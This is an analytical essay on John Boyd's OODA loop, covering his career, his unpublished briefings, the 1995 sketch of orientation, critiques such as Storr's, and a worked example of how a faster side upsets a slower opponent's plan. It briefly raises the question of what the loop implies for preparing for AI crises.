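# Boyd's OODA Loop: Speed of Adaptation versus Deliberate Planning, in War and in AI Crises

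## John Boyd and the dispute between speed and planning

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is an account of how a person or an organisation copes with change. John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel, developed it between the mid-1970s and 1995 while trying to explain why larger armies so often lose to smaller ones. He concluded that the winners had usually changed the situation faster than the losers could make sense of it. Armed forces adopted the loop, followed by business consultants and sports instructors. Its popular lesson is that the side that adapts quickly beats the side that follows a detailed plan. This also matters outside war, because anyone who prepares for an emergency has to divide money and attention between writing plans and building the ability to react.

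### Boyd's career

Grant Hammond, who wrote the first book on Boyd's ideas, recounts Boyd's life in the introduction to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Air University Press's posthumous edition of Boyd's slides. Boyd served briefly with the Army in occupied Japan, joined the Air Force in 1951 and flew in Korea at the end of the war. He then spent six years at the Fighter Weapons School at Nellis base in Nevada, where he had a standing bet of 40 dollars that he could let any pilot start on his tail and be in position to shoot that pilot down within 40 seconds. Hammond reports that he never lost. At night he wrote the "Aerial Attack Study", the first manual of air combat between jets. The Air Force rejected it, but pilots passed copies from squadron to squadron, and the Air Force eventually adopted it.

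Boyd's next posting, at Eglin base in Florida, made him an analyst. There he and Tom Christie, a civilian mathematician, developed energy-maneuverability theory, a method for comparing what different fighters can do at each speed and altitude. Boyd ran the calculations on computer time charged to dummy accounts. They showed that every Soviet fighter could outmanoeuvre its American counterpart. The Air Force nearly court-martialled him, then gave him two awards for the work. At the Pentagon he helped to turn the F-15 from an 80,000-pound swing-wing design into a smaller aircraft. He still thought it too big and too expensive, and he began work without approval on the lighter fighter that became the F-16.

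Boyd retired in 1975 and stayed on as a consultant to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. For the next ten years he was a central figure behind the scenes in a movement to reform the US military, which drew in journalists, congressional staff and some 130 members of the House of Representatives. He also helped persuade the Marine Corps to adopt maneuver warfare, which uses surprise and movement to break up an enemy's cohesion, whereas attrition warfare uses firepower to wear down his forces. The historian Hankins (2018) writes that Air Force officers either love or hate Boyd. Hammond admires Boyd, so his account is more reliable on dates and postings than in its judgments.

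### What he left behind

Boyd taught through briefings, and gave more than 1,500 of them according to Hammond's foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025). The complete set took about fifteen hours to deliver. The slides were terse, and Boyd kept the explanations in his head. He published nothing in the ordinary way because he never thought the work complete. Apart from the flying manual and a few early papers, he left one essay and several sets of slides.

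| Work | Date | Form and subject |
|---|---|---|
| "Destruction and Creation" | 3 September 1976 | Essay of 15 pages on how people break up and rebuild their ideas about a world they can never know with certainty |
| "Patterns of Conflict" | First draft 1977, final draft 1987, later changes by hand | 193 slides on military history from Sun Tzu onwards, in search of what the winners had in common |
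| "Organic Design for Command and Control" | First draft 1982 | 37 slides on leadership, and on how people cooperate when events move fast |
| "The Strategic Game of ? and ?" | First draft 1986 | 58 slides on strategy as a matter of interaction and isolation |
| "Conceptual Spiral" | 1992 | 27 slides on how science and engineering keep producing novelty, and with it uncertainty |
| "The Essence of Winning and Losing" | 28 June 1995 | Four slides that condense the rest, with Boyd's own drawing of the loop |

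In the late 1980s Boyd bound the essay and the briefings he had by then into a volume with a green cover, which his followers call the Green Book. His associate Chet Richards recalls on his website, Slightly East of New, that Boyd kept changing "Patterns of Conflict" long after its last dated version. Richards thinks Boyd had lost his typist and couldn't easily produce a clean copy. Hammond has seen 19 versions of the whole collection. In *Opportunity Lost*, Ian Brown (2021), a Marine officer who has worked through the papers, counts 33 slide versions of "Patterns" and 44 of the other briefings, with all 44 later than 1980. According to Marine Corps University's *John Boyd Collection*, the archive at Quantico, Virginia, holds the papers, along with Boyd's handwritten notes and the articles and extracts in whose margins he argued with the writers.

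So two people who disagree about what Boyd meant may well be reading different texts, and neither text contains what he said aloud. For example, Stephen Robinson, an Australian author, argued in *The Blind Strategist* (2021) that Boyd had uncritically trusted Basil Liddell Hart, the British theorist of the "indirect approach", and had built on bad history as a result. Brown answered from the tapes. In about 1986 Boyd told a group of congressional staff that Liddell Hart's book was "a lot of garbage", and in a 1989 lecture he mentioned Liddell Hart only six times, compared with 37 times for Sun Tzu and 46 for Clausewitz. This is a good answer on Liddell Hart, but it also shows how hard it is to settle what Boyd thought, because a defender can nearly always meet a critic's quotation with a later version or a recording. Until Brown and Osinga printed transcripts in 2025, checking meant listening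 to old cassettes on which the lecturer is hard to hear.

### The loop and four terms

Suppose a driver on a side street observes a ball rolling out between two parked cars. She then orients, knowing from experience that a child often follows a ball, and sees it as a warning. She decides to brake, and she acts. The car slows, the scene changes, and she observes again. A visitor from a place without street games might see the ball just as early but drive on, because he wouldn't expect a child to follow it.

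Most people know the loop as those four steps in a circle. Boyd never drew that circle. For years he drew no diagram of the loop at all, and the one he made in 1995 is much more complicated. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* traces the expression "operating inside the OODA loop" to the mid-1970s at the latest, and adds that Boyd never wrote down what the loop was. In 1989 he was still describing it to audiences as one step after another.

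A *deliberate plan* is a course of action that people work out before an event, assigning tasks, resources and timings. A hospital beside a river might have a flood plan that sets which wards leave first, in whose ambulances and by which road. A *trigger* is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a prepared action. The hospital's staff might agree, for example, to start moving patients when the river gauge reads four metres. Boyd defined adaptability as the "power to adjust or change" when something unforeseen happens, and *adaptation* is what the staff do if they find the road under water. The hospital needs both planning and adaptation, and the dispute is over how much of each.

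*Tempo* is the pace and rhythm at which one side acts, relative to the other side's ability to respond. A boxer who lands a second punch while his opponent is still covering up against the first has the higher tempo, even if both are slow for boxers. Hammond, summarising Boyd, stresses rhythm as much as pace and says that a side in command of the tempo also knows when to slow down.

### Where the loop came from

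Boyd denied that the loop came from the Korean War, though most accounts trace it there. In those accounts, he flew an F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15, noticed that American pilots won because they could see and react sooner, and later generalised the lesson to all conflict. In the early 1980s Roger Spiller, a professor at the Army's Combat Studies Institute, wrote a critique of "Patterns of Conflict", and Boyd annotated his copy. Beside the passage on the loop's origin, in a note Brown reproduces, Boyd wrote "No", and then that it came from "work and anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests of YF-16/17".

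General Dynamics built the YF-16 prototype and Northrop the YF-17 in the early 1970s, and the YF-16 became the F-16. According to Brown, Boyd was struck in the tests by how much pilots varied in performance and perception. The opening slides of "Patterns" fit this account. They start with the need for a fighter that can both lose and gain energy more quickly than its opponent while out-turning him. Boyd calls the resulting abrupt changes of manoeuvre "fast transients", and only then moves to the general idea of getting inside an adversary's loop. Slightly East of New's *What was Boyd Thinking?* (2018) includes a recollection by Chuck Spinney, a close associate, that Boyd at first spoke of "ODA", for orientation, decision and action. Boyd was then running development planning on the Air Staff, and he put "observation" in front later.

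Boyd is partly responsible for the Korean version. On the slide after the one that introduces the loop, he lists three examples: the German defeat of France in 1940, "F-86 vs. MiG-15", and an Israeli raid of 1976. Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd, also counts Korea among the experiences that formed Boyd's thinking. The fairest reading is that Boyd, who had flown in Korea, came to the idea through the prototypes and then saw that it would fit the older war. Robinson told the Korean story in the main text of his book and put Boyd's own version in an endnote. He has since withdrawn the kill ratio on which he based the Korean story, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* (From Balloons to Drones).

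Whether Boyd drew his theory from Korea or from test flights affects how much confidence it deserves. A theory drawn from Korea would have had a successful air campaign behind it from the start. Boyd instead began with a hunch from test flights about how abrupt change affects a pilot's grasp of events, then pursued it through reading. Osinga, who admires him, concedes that Boyd "used (or cherry-picked)" history to support patterns he had already noticed in the air.

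### How much of the slogan is Boyd's

Boyd certainly argued for both speed and adaptation. In "Patterns of Conflict", he advised anyone who wants to win to keep up a "faster tempo or rhythm" than the enemy, and preferably to get inside the enemy's loop, so that events keep changing faster than the enemy can make sense of them. He repeatedly uses the phrase "more quickly", and he quotes with approval a German general who considered each minute ahead of the enemy an advantage. His strategic aim is to reduce the enemy's capacity to adapt and improve one's own, until the enemy cannot cope with events and one's own side can.

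Boyd does not set adaptation against planning as such anywhere in "Patterns". "Plan" is one of five headings in his summary of successful operations, alongside goal, action, support and command. He wants senior commanders to fix aims, allocate resources and "sketch flexible plans", and to leave quick tactical decisions to their subordinates. He credits the young Napoleon with plans that included a variation for each thing the enemy might do, and he lists "plan with several branches" among the ideas that Napoleon took from eighteenth-century writers. He does want to wreck the enemy's plans, an aim he took from Sun Tzu.

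Boyd attacks uniformity. He complains that the nineteenth-century strategists Napoleon, Clausewitz and Jomini wanted "adaptability at the top and regularity at the bottom", and that as a result their soldiers advanced in formations any defender could predict. He blames the slaughter of the First World War partly on senior officers who were unwilling to give up control. This criticism applies to a detailed plan that leaves no choice to the people carrying it out, but not obviously to one with alternatives built in.

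The slogan is a later simplification, made mostly by other people. In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised American forces "OODA-loop dominance" in their policy paper *Joint Vision 2010*, meaning that they would go through the four steps much faster than any opponent. In 2003 General Tommy Franks used the same idea to explain the quick defeat of Iraq's army. Brown and Osinga regard "rapid OODA looping" as a misreading that has replaced the theory, which Osinga thinks is really about the adaptability of individuals and organisations. They have a point, since Boyd lists rapidity alongside variety, harmony and initiative and gives it no priority. But the emphasis on speed does appear on page after page of his slides, and for two decades after his death most readers had the slides without the lectures.

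The strong claim, whoever coined it, is that a side which senses and adapts faster will defeat a side with a better plan. It is still the interesting claim for anyone preparing for an emergency. Is it true, and if only sometimes, when? Does the answer tell governments and the companies that build AI how to prepare for an AI crisis, a period of days to months in which AI systems cause or threaten severe harm and decisions cannot wait for normal procedure? Boyd was thinking about enemies who have intentions and can be confused and frightened into giving up. An AI crisis might involve such an enemy, a system that nobody controls, or only a fault that is spreading faster than anyone can understand it.

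## The parts of the loop and why orientation governs the rest

Comparing quick adaptation with good planning is easier if we know what people do when they adapt. Boyd's fullest account of this is his 1995 drawing of the loop. A hypothetical example shows how the drawing differs from the four-step circle.

Suppose three patients on a hospital ward develop a fever and a cough in the same winter week. Staff who treat the OODA loop as a simple circle observe the symptoms, orient by comparing them with illnesses they know, decide that this is influenza, and act by giving antiviral drugs and moving the patients to side rooms. Two days later they observe again. The patients are worse, the influenza tests are negative and two more people have fallen ill, so the staff repeat the steps. On this account, the ward would improve by repeating the steps faster, with more frequent rounds and shorter meetings.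 The circle includes a step called "orient", but it doesn't explain why the staff thought of influenza or how they might come to think of something else, which is what matters most here.

### The 1995 sketch

In *The Essence of Winning & Losing*, Boyd (1995) drew observation, orientation, decision and action from left to right, joined by arrows marked "feed forward". He added other arrows that run backwards or skip a stage. A printing error cut off part of the drawing in the 2018 edition of his slides, but Air University's *Errata* has the full version.

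Five things feed into observation. On the ward, "unfolding circumstances" are the patients' changing condition, and "outside information" might be a bulletin from the health authority. Feedback is the result of what the staff have decided and done, such as a patient's response to a drug. The "unfolding interaction with environment" matters because the staff's own actions change what they can observe. Once the patients are in side rooms, nurses pass less often and hear less. The fifth input, which comes from orientation, is the staff's existing idea of what to look for.

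Inside orientation Boyd placed five elements and linked them all to one another. He named them without defining them.

| Element | Ordinary meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic heritage | Abilities and reflexes that people are born with | Tired people think slowly at four in the morning, and frightened people freeze |
| Cultural traditions | Habits and assumptions that a group shares | Junior nurses do not contradict senior doctors |
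| Previous experiences | What each person has lived through | For ten winters every such cough was influenza, but one nurse worked through the SARS outbreak of 2003 |
| New information | What has just come in | Two patients mention that their food has no taste |
| Analyses and synthesis | Taking ideas apart and combining the pieces | A doctor asks what the sick people have in common besides their symptoms |

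Boyd cared most about analysis and synthesis. In the transcript of his lecture *Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd (1989) asked his audience to imagine some people who had seen pyramids only from the side and took them for triangles, and others who had seen them only from above and took them for squares with crossing diagonals. Each group would think the other stupid, and each would be partly right. He also said that he took the word "analyst" as an insult, because someone who can only take things apart has half the skill.

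In the drawing, Boyd also labels decision "hypothesis" and action "test". This follows his view of science, which he described in "Conceptual Spiral" as a self-correcting process of observation, hypothesis and test. On the ward, the doctor's decision is a guess that staff who feel well are carrying the infection from room to room, and testing everyone who works there will show whether she is right. The decision itself also feeds back into observation. Once she has made the guess, the doctor notices that nobody has recorded which nurse visited which patient, so she has something new to look for before she has acted.

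The most important arrows in Boyd's drawing start at orientation. In his note under it, he wrote that "orientation shapes observation, shapes decision, shapes action", and that what people then observe shapes orientation in turn. The ward's charts have a box for temperature but none for taste, so the nurses hear the remark about food and don't write it down. If they made their rounds twice as often, they would still fill in the same boxes. The nurse who remembers SARS might point out the connection, if the ward's habits allow her to speak.

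Boyd thought he saw this happen in the American car industry. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, by Richards and Rivera, includes the notes he made in his copy of *The Machine That Changed the World*, a 1990 book by MIT researchers about how Toyota makes cars. The researchers had interviewed managers from a General Motors plant who had just toured NUMMI, the California factory that Toyota and General Motors ran together. One manager was sure the factory had hidden stocks and repair areas, because he had seen too little of either. Boyd wrote above the passage that such men "possessed mental images that could neither appreciate nor cope with what's really going on". NUMMI had opened in 1984, and Richards and Rivera quote a reporter's estimate that General Motors took 15 years to take its lessons seriously. Costs, unions and company politics may explain some of that delay. The manager's remark is better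 evidence for Boyd, because the manager had seen the factory himself and dismissed what didn't fit his idea of one.

This is why Boyd changed his definition of agility. At a Defense Department conference in 1988, he described it as the ability to move from one orientation to another. Richards, who had thought of agility as how fast a person goes around the loop, adopted the new definition the following year.

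### Acting without an explicit decision

Two of the arrows that leave orientation are labeled "implicit guidance and control". One goes straight to action, skipping decision. For example, a nurse who hears a wet cough pulls on a mask without considering the alternatives. Richards (2020) writes in *Boyd's OODA Loop* that most of what people do in a conflict should happen this way, with no written or spoken order. Boyd called this knack *Fingerspitzengefühl*, German for "fingertip feeling". People must still select an action, and Richards concludes that they do so within orientation, using their picture of the world to predict what each action would do.

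Gary Klein, an American psychologist, had evidence for something similar. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire officers about hard decisions, expecting to learn how they compared options under pressure. The officers mostly said they hadn't compared any. They recognised a fire as a kind they knew, which gave them a sense of what would happen next, what to watch and what to do. If there was time, an officer imagined carrying out the action and changed it if he foresaw trouble. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making and described it in his book *Sources of Power*. Richards cites the book to argue that people who must go through every stage before they act are too slow and too easy to disrupt.

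One of Klein's cases is close to what Boyd had in mind. A lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire, but the water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and shortly afterwards the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about. He had noticed only that the fire did not behave like a kitchen fire, and that was enough to make him act.

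Klein's findings support Boyd's arrows from orientation to action and to observation, the latter because the officers knew where to look once they recognized a situation. This support is limited because Klein relied largely on people's memories, and people may forget alternatives they considered briefly. He also chose experts, and an officer who has fought hundreds of fires has learned something reliable because fires obey the same physics every time. An enemy, however, may study what his opponent has learned and use it to mislead him.

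A new kind of event is harder still. Richards points to Karl Weick's study of the Mann Gulch fire in Montana, which cut off a crew of smokejumpers in August 1949. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit the grass in front of him, lay down in the ashes and called to his men to join him. None did, and 13 men died. Dodge had invented an action on the spot, much as Boyd would have wished, but the others recognized a fire they should run from, and lighting another one made no sense to them.

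Richards would not rely on implicit guidance where nuclear weapons or money are involved, where the law requires a record, or with people who lack the experience. He also warns about the arrow from orientation to observation. People tend to notice whatever confirms what they already think, which makes them surer of it, and so they notice still less that contradicts it. Boyd's followers call this "incestuous amplification". Richards illustrates it with a well-known film of people passing a ball while a person in a gorilla suit walks through the group. He says that about 70 per cent of viewers miss the gorilla, though in the original 1999 experiment about half did. Those viewers were counting passes, so the film is better evidence about attention than about belief. On the ward, nurses miss contrary evidence even without bias, because their charts were designed with influenza in mind.

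### Breaking up a model and building another

In his 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation", nearly twenty years before he drew the loop, Boyd tried to explain why a good orientation goes bad. He starts from the premise that people want to survive on their own terms, which requires being able to act independently. To act well they must make decisions, and to make decisions they need concepts, by which he means mental patterns that represent reality.

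Boyd describes two steps in forming a new concept. People first separate the parts of their existing concepts from the wholes to which they belong, which he calls "destructive deduction". They then look for something that connects parts from different wholes, which he calls "creative induction". In later talks his example was a snowmobile, which someone makes by combining the skis from a skier, the outboard motor from a boat, the handlebars from a bicycle and the treads from a tank. He can't do it while he still thinks of treads as belonging to tanks. Boyd says people should then check that they can trace their way back from the new concept to its parts without contradiction, and that the concept matches what they observe.

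Once a concept passes both checks, people stop looking for alternatives and start refining it. They test it against finer and finer observations, but they built it from coarser ones, so sooner or later something doesn't fit. The concept also guides what they choose to observe. Boyd draws heavily here on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He concludes that a continued inward effort to improve the match "will only increase the degree of mismatch". The solution is to break up the concept and build a broader one, which will eventually need to be broken up too.

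If the ward staff, for example, had spent ten years improving their response to influenza, with quicker tests and better side rooms, they would have become very good at handling influenza but no better at noticing a different illness.

The conclusion is too strong as a general law, however, because refinement often works. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly wrong, and predicted a planet nearer the Sun. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a theory that replaced Newton's. Le Verrier faced a mismatch both times, and Boyd's essay gives no test for deciding when to refine a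 theory and when to start again, a difficulty that anyone in a crisis also faces.

Boyd made a weaker and more believable version of this claim in "Conceptual Spiral" in 1992. He wrote that people whose theories come from one range of information will have growing difficulty with events that move outside that range, unless they use the new information to change their theories.

### Gödel, Heisenberg and the second law

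In 1976 Boyd wanted to show that the mismatch was unavoidable, and he called on three famous results from mathematics and physics.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a procedure can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. He also proved that such a system cannot establish its own consistency. Boyd reports both results fairly, and he knows that Gerhard Gentzen later proved arithmetic consistent by using methods from outside it. But Boyd wrongly applies Gödel's results to "two kinds of consistency", that of a concept and that of the match between concept and reality. For Gödel, a system is consistent if no two of its provable statements contradict each other. His results concern only what follows from a set of axioms, not how well ideas match the world. They don't apply to a ward's notion of influenza, which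 is not a formal system.

The physics is further from the subject. Werner Heisenberg showed in 1927 that nobody can fix both the position and the velocity of a particle exactly. Boyd writes this as

ΔV × ΔQ ≥ h/m

where ΔV is the uncertainty in velocity, ΔQ the uncertainty in position, h Planck's constant and m the mass. (Textbooks now put a smaller number on the right, which makes no difference here.) For a soldier of 70 kilograms the right-hand side is about 10⁻³⁵ square metres per second. An observer who knew the soldier's position to a millimetre could in principle know his speed to within 10⁻³² metres per second, so the principle sets no limit that a commander would ever meet. Boyd saw that the effect fades as mass increases. He went on anyway to argue that whenever an observer is no more precise than the thing observed, he will see erratic behaviour. Something like this does happen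 when managers study their own staff, since people may behave differently when they know that someone is watching. Better evidence would come from studies of people, and Boyd knew of some. A reading list that Richards and Rivera reproduce puts Heisenberg beside the Hawthorne study, the research at an American factory where workers seemed to produce more because researchers were paying attention to them. Later scholars have disputed even that result.

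According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Boyd extended "entropy" to cover the confusion in "any physical or information activity", and "isolated system" to include any group without orderly communication with the outside. But a hospital ward whose staff read few bulletins still takes in food, electricity and patients, so it is not isolated in the physical sense, and thermodynamics does not connect its lack of news with a rise in entropy.

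The three borrowings are analogies and prove nothing about organisations, which Boyd's admirers have been reluctant to admit. In his foreword to Brown and Osinga's book, Hammond presents Boyd's concepts as grounded in science. In a December 2025 post, Richards wrote that the world people live in, as their mental models present it, "is indeed governed by Gödel's Theorem". The advice in the essay doesn't need this support. The world changes, people see it through ideas they formed earlier, and those ideas influence what they check, so somebody has to bring in information from outside. Because this is a claim about how people behave, cases such as the General Motors tour can support it and Gödel's theorem cannot.

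### Whether there is a loop at all

Jim Storr, a British officer, concluded that "there is no OODA loop." Osinga quotes him in his 2005 doctoral dissertation, and Richards takes the quotation from there. Storr assumed that an army division needs about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so one trip round the loop would take at least 36 hours. But divisions reacted much faster in the 1991 Gulf War and other recent campaigns. Storr's explanation was that armies observe, orient and act all the time and decide now and then, rather than waiting until they have acted to observe again. He also thought the idea of getting inside an enemy's decision cycle was deeply flawed.

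This argument against the circle works. If the four steps came strictly one after another, a division could not react in less than 36 hours, but divisions do react faster than that. A staff plans tomorrow's operation while today's is under way, and each battalion and tank crew reacts on its own timescale, so one could keep a sort of circle by describing many loops. But those loops overlap and interrupt one another, so Storr's point about continuous observation stands.

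Richards replies that Boyd never drew the circle, and Osinga treats it as a popularised interpretation. They are right about the drawing. In the 1995 sketch, information reaches observation from several directions at once, and one path to action skips decision. This is very close to how Storr describes a division. Boyd also put the word "loop" in quotation marks in the sketch's title. Slightly East of New's *Influence strategies* reports that the phrase "OODA loop" appears by itself on only five of the 319 slides Boyd made before the sketch.

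Boyd's defenders are less convincing when they suggest that the circle was other people's mistake. Richards writes in his 2020 article that Boyd never described the loop as a sequential process in any of his presentations on strategy, but soon adds that Boyd would informally describe it very much like the circle when he gave his briefings. In "Patterns of Conflict" Boyd wrote of an "observation-orientation-decision-action time cycle or loop". Richards drew it as four words in a cycle for a 1989 briefing to the aircraft maker Lockheed, citing "Patterns" as his source. According to Richards, Boyd realised that a simple circle was inadequate only in the early 1990s, while preparing his last briefing, and then worked through many drafts. So Storr was right about the loop that Boyd had described to audiences for most of his career, and Boyd had conceded the point by redrawing it.

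Few readers noticed the concession. Greenwood and Hoffman, Marine officers who value Boyd's theories, still call the loop his "simple decision-making model" in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*. Richards, in *Boyd’s OODA “Loop”*, denies that it is a model of decision making. Even Hammond's 2025 foreword takes the four steps in order, with a question for each of the first three, beginning with "Why do we do this, this way?", and the command "Try it!" for the last.

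Hammond's version does describe learning well. Richards finds a true circle inside the 1995 sketch, running from observation through analysis and synthesis to hypothesis and test. The order matters here because nobody can learn from a test before running it. This slower process produces the actions that people can later perform without stopping to decide, and it continues alongside them. On the ward, nurses put on masks and isolate patients all day by habit, while the doctor's guess about healthy carriers takes a week to confirm. If the guess is right, masks for everyone become the new habit.

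Speed therefore means different things in the two processes. A ward can act quickly on what its staff recognise but be slow to see that they have recognised the wrong illness, and the more practised the staff are, the less reason they have to doubt themselves. The claim that a faster side will beat a side with a better plan could refer to either kind of speed, so it helps to ask which is meant.

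## How a faster side is supposed to make an opponent's plan fail

Nurses on a busy ward can mistake an illness even when nobody is trying to mislead them, but in war an opponent is trying to. Boyd's "Patterns of Conflict" explains how one side can steadily worsen its opponent's understanding of events until the opponent's plan no longer fits what is happening. The explanation begins with aircraft.

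### From dogfights to conflict in general

Suppose a fighter pilot has an enemy closing fast behind him. He turns hard and sheds speed, and the pursuer, who can't slow down as quickly, shoots past, leaving the first pilot in the better position behind him. Boyd called this kind of manoeuvre a "buttonhook", and thought the same ability would let a pilot stay behind an enemy who was turning hard. A buttonhook is an example of a fast transient, his term for an abrupt and irregular change of manoeuvre. "Fast" describes the change, and the aircraft may be flying more slowly than its opponent.

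Richards (2013), in *John Boyd, Conceptual Spiral, and the meaning of life*, connects the term "fast transients" with a small NASA contract that Boyd took on after he retired, which required him to explain why fights in simulators came out differently from mock fights in the air. Boyd introduced the term in an August 1976 briefing. Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010) explains that until the late 1960s aircraft designers had worked on gaining energy, which means flying higher and faster, and had neglected the ability to lose it.

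On the next chart of the briefing, Boyd extended this idea from air combat to conflict in general, which changed the reason the opponent loses. A pursuer who overshoots may understand exactly what is happening, but his aircraft is too heavy and too fast for him to do anything about it. In the general version, the opponent loses because he misunderstands what is happening. Boyd wanted a faster tempo because it makes one's own side look unpredictable, so that adversaries cannot form "mental images or pictures" that agree with what they face.

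### Two days against five

Boyd's slides describe a side that acts quickly and in no regular pattern. By the time its opponent has understood a move, the situation has changed again, so the opponent responds sensibly to circumstances that no longer exist. The results repeatedly differ from what it expected. As these mismatches accumulate, its people become confused and stop trusting their information and one another. Eventually the parts of its army no longer act together, and each one fights or gives up by itself.

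Suppose two armies face each other across a river with a bridge and, some way upstream, a ford. The attacker needs two days to notice a change, decide what to do and act. The defender needs five, because reports pass up through several headquarters and orders pass back down. He has a small guard at each crossing and a reserve camped inland. He plans to wait until the attacker chooses a crossing, then send the reserve there to repel the attack.

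| Day | What the defender's plan assumes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The enemy is crossing at the ford, so the reserve must go there | The attacker's main force is at the ford |
| 2 | The reserve will meet the enemy at the ford | A small, noisy party remains at the ford, and the main force is attacking the bridge |
| 4 | The reserve will meet the enemy at the ford | The main force is across the bridge |
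| 5 | The reserve reaches the ford, finds only the small party, and receives orders to retake the bridge | The main force is still near the bridge |
| 6 | The enemy will defend the bridge | The main force is marching on the depot that feeds the defender's army |
| 8 | The enemy will defend the bridge | The depot has fallen |
| 10 | The reserve reaches the bridge, ready for battle, and expects food to follow | There is no enemy at the bridge, and no food will come |

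The defender gave two orders, and each was right on the day he gave it. Both times, the attacker made two more moves before the order took effect. By day 10, the defender had lost the river and his supplies without fighting a large battle.

This defender would still arrive too late if it observed all the time and didn't take turns with its opponent, which is how armies work according to Jim Storr's objection to the loop. Its headquarters would notice the attack on the bridge on day 2 and could redirect the reserve without waiting until day 5. But if a response still takes five days, the reserve reaches the bridge on day 7, and the attacker left on day 6. The defender fails because of the delay between an event and the response to it, however many responses overlap. Cancelling each order when fresh news arrives is no better, since the reserve would spend its time marching back and forth.

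The example's assumptions favor Boyd, however. The attacker always knows where the defender is weak, his troops never tire, and the defender has prepared nothing that works without an order from headquarters. If the guards had standing instructions to blow up the bridge as soon as enemy troops approached it, the attack would have stalled on day 2, even with headquarters responding just as slowly. So the example shows how a plan fails when everything in it depends on one late response, not that planning fails in general.

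### What "inside the loop" means

Boyd's stated aim is to "compress own time" and "stretch-out adversary time". The attacker at the river could do either. If he hid each move for two days, the defender's response would come seven days after the event, and the attacker could make three and a half moves in that time. To fit that many moves into the original five days, he would have to cut his own response time from two days to less than a day and a half, which tired troops might well find harder than hiding their moves.

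Near the end of "Patterns", Boyd says that variety and rapidity increase the enemy's friction, Clausewitz's word for the small difficulties that slow everything down in war, and so stretch out the enemy's time. Harmony and initiative reduce a side's own friction and compress its own time. Linking rapidity to the enemy's time looks odd, but Boyd seems to think that a side saves its own time mainly through people who act without being told and whose actions fit together, while its quickness matters for the effect on the enemy.

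Boyd never formally defined operating inside an opponent's loop, but he came close on one slide. There he recommends that a side observe, orient, decide and act "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". He then writes "or put another way" and describes operating inside the adversary's loops, so he evidently took the two to mean the same. Only one of the three terms is about speed. Acting inconspicuously delays the enemy's observation, as German assault squads did in 1918 when they advanced in small scattered groups behind gas and smoke, and acting irregularly stops him predicting what comes next. In the wrap-up Boyd lists four qualities, "more subtle, more indistinct, more irregular, and quicker", and then adds "yet appear to be otherwise", which implies that a quicker side will sometimes want to look slow.

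The argument depends on the faster side moving irregularly. Suppose the attacker at the river switched between the ford and the bridge exactly every two days, so that he reached the bridge on days 2, 6 and 10. By day 6 the defender could see the pattern and send his reserve to the bridge, where it would arrive on day 11, while the attacker was still there. A defender who needs five days can beat an attacker who needs two if he can predict where the attacker will be. Boyd warned that without a variety of possibilities, the adversary gets a chance to read events and adapt to them.

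### Expected and unexpected moves

Boyd drew on Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*, which he dated to about 400 BC, for a method of producing mismatches. Sun Tzu pairs two kinds of move. The enemy sees and expects the *cheng* move, which holds his attention and his troops, while the *ch'i* move strikes where he isn't ready. Boyd matched the pair with two German terms, *Nebenpunkte* for supporting efforts and *Schwerpunkt* for the main effort. In his account, the enemy observes or imagines the cheng move but must react to the ch'i move, and the mismatch between the two disorients him.

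At the river, the noisy party at the ford is the cheng move and the attack on the bridge is the ch'i move. Five days later the enemy expects an attack at the bridge, and it comes at the depot instead. Whether a move is cheng or ch'i depends on what the enemy expects at the time. Boyd describes armies from about 300 BC to AD 1400 that could use light and heavy troops in either role. Light troops with bows could harass an enemy until his ranks broke up, and then heavy troops could charge him. Heavy troops could also threaten him until he closed his ranks, which made him an easy target for the archers.

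This part of the argument hardly depends on speed. A small party that takes a week to build rafts in full view may hold a defender's attention better than one that dashes about. But if he could see that the party at the ford was too weak to do any harm, he would leave it to the guards.

### From confusion to collapse

The remaining steps of the argument are about people, and they are harder to check than the earlier ones about time and information. Boyd defines disorientation as a mismatch between the events a person observes or anticipates and those he has to react to. He calls it surprise when extreme change causes it in a short time, and shock when it paralyses people. On another slide he replaces both terms with overload, meaning more threatening events than someone can adapt to or endure.

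Boyd wanted to put the enemy into a world of "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, argues that Boyd deliberately ordered the list from the mildest effect to the worst. In his reading, each condition is harder to recover from than the one before, so a little uncertainty can lead to collapse. A commander who can't hope to cause panic can still aim for doubt, which slows the enemy's decisions. Price is probably right about what Boyd meant, because Boyd repeats the words in the same order on several slides and in one place writes of doubt and uncertainty that "magnify into panic and chaos".

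Armies may not break down in that order. The defender at the river might lose the bridge and the depot and still have soldiers who trust their officers, and they could retreat in good order and fight again. Boyd allowed for this by naming a counterweight for each pressure: initiative against menace, adaptability against uncertainty, and harmony against mistrust. He also thought it "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" to break an enemy's will without severing the bonds that hold him together, so even by his account a run of mismatches may not be enough. The signs of success he lists, such as spreading confusion and large numbers of prisoners, appear only once the collapse has begun, so a commander can't use them to predict how many surprises it will take.

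### Choosing the moment

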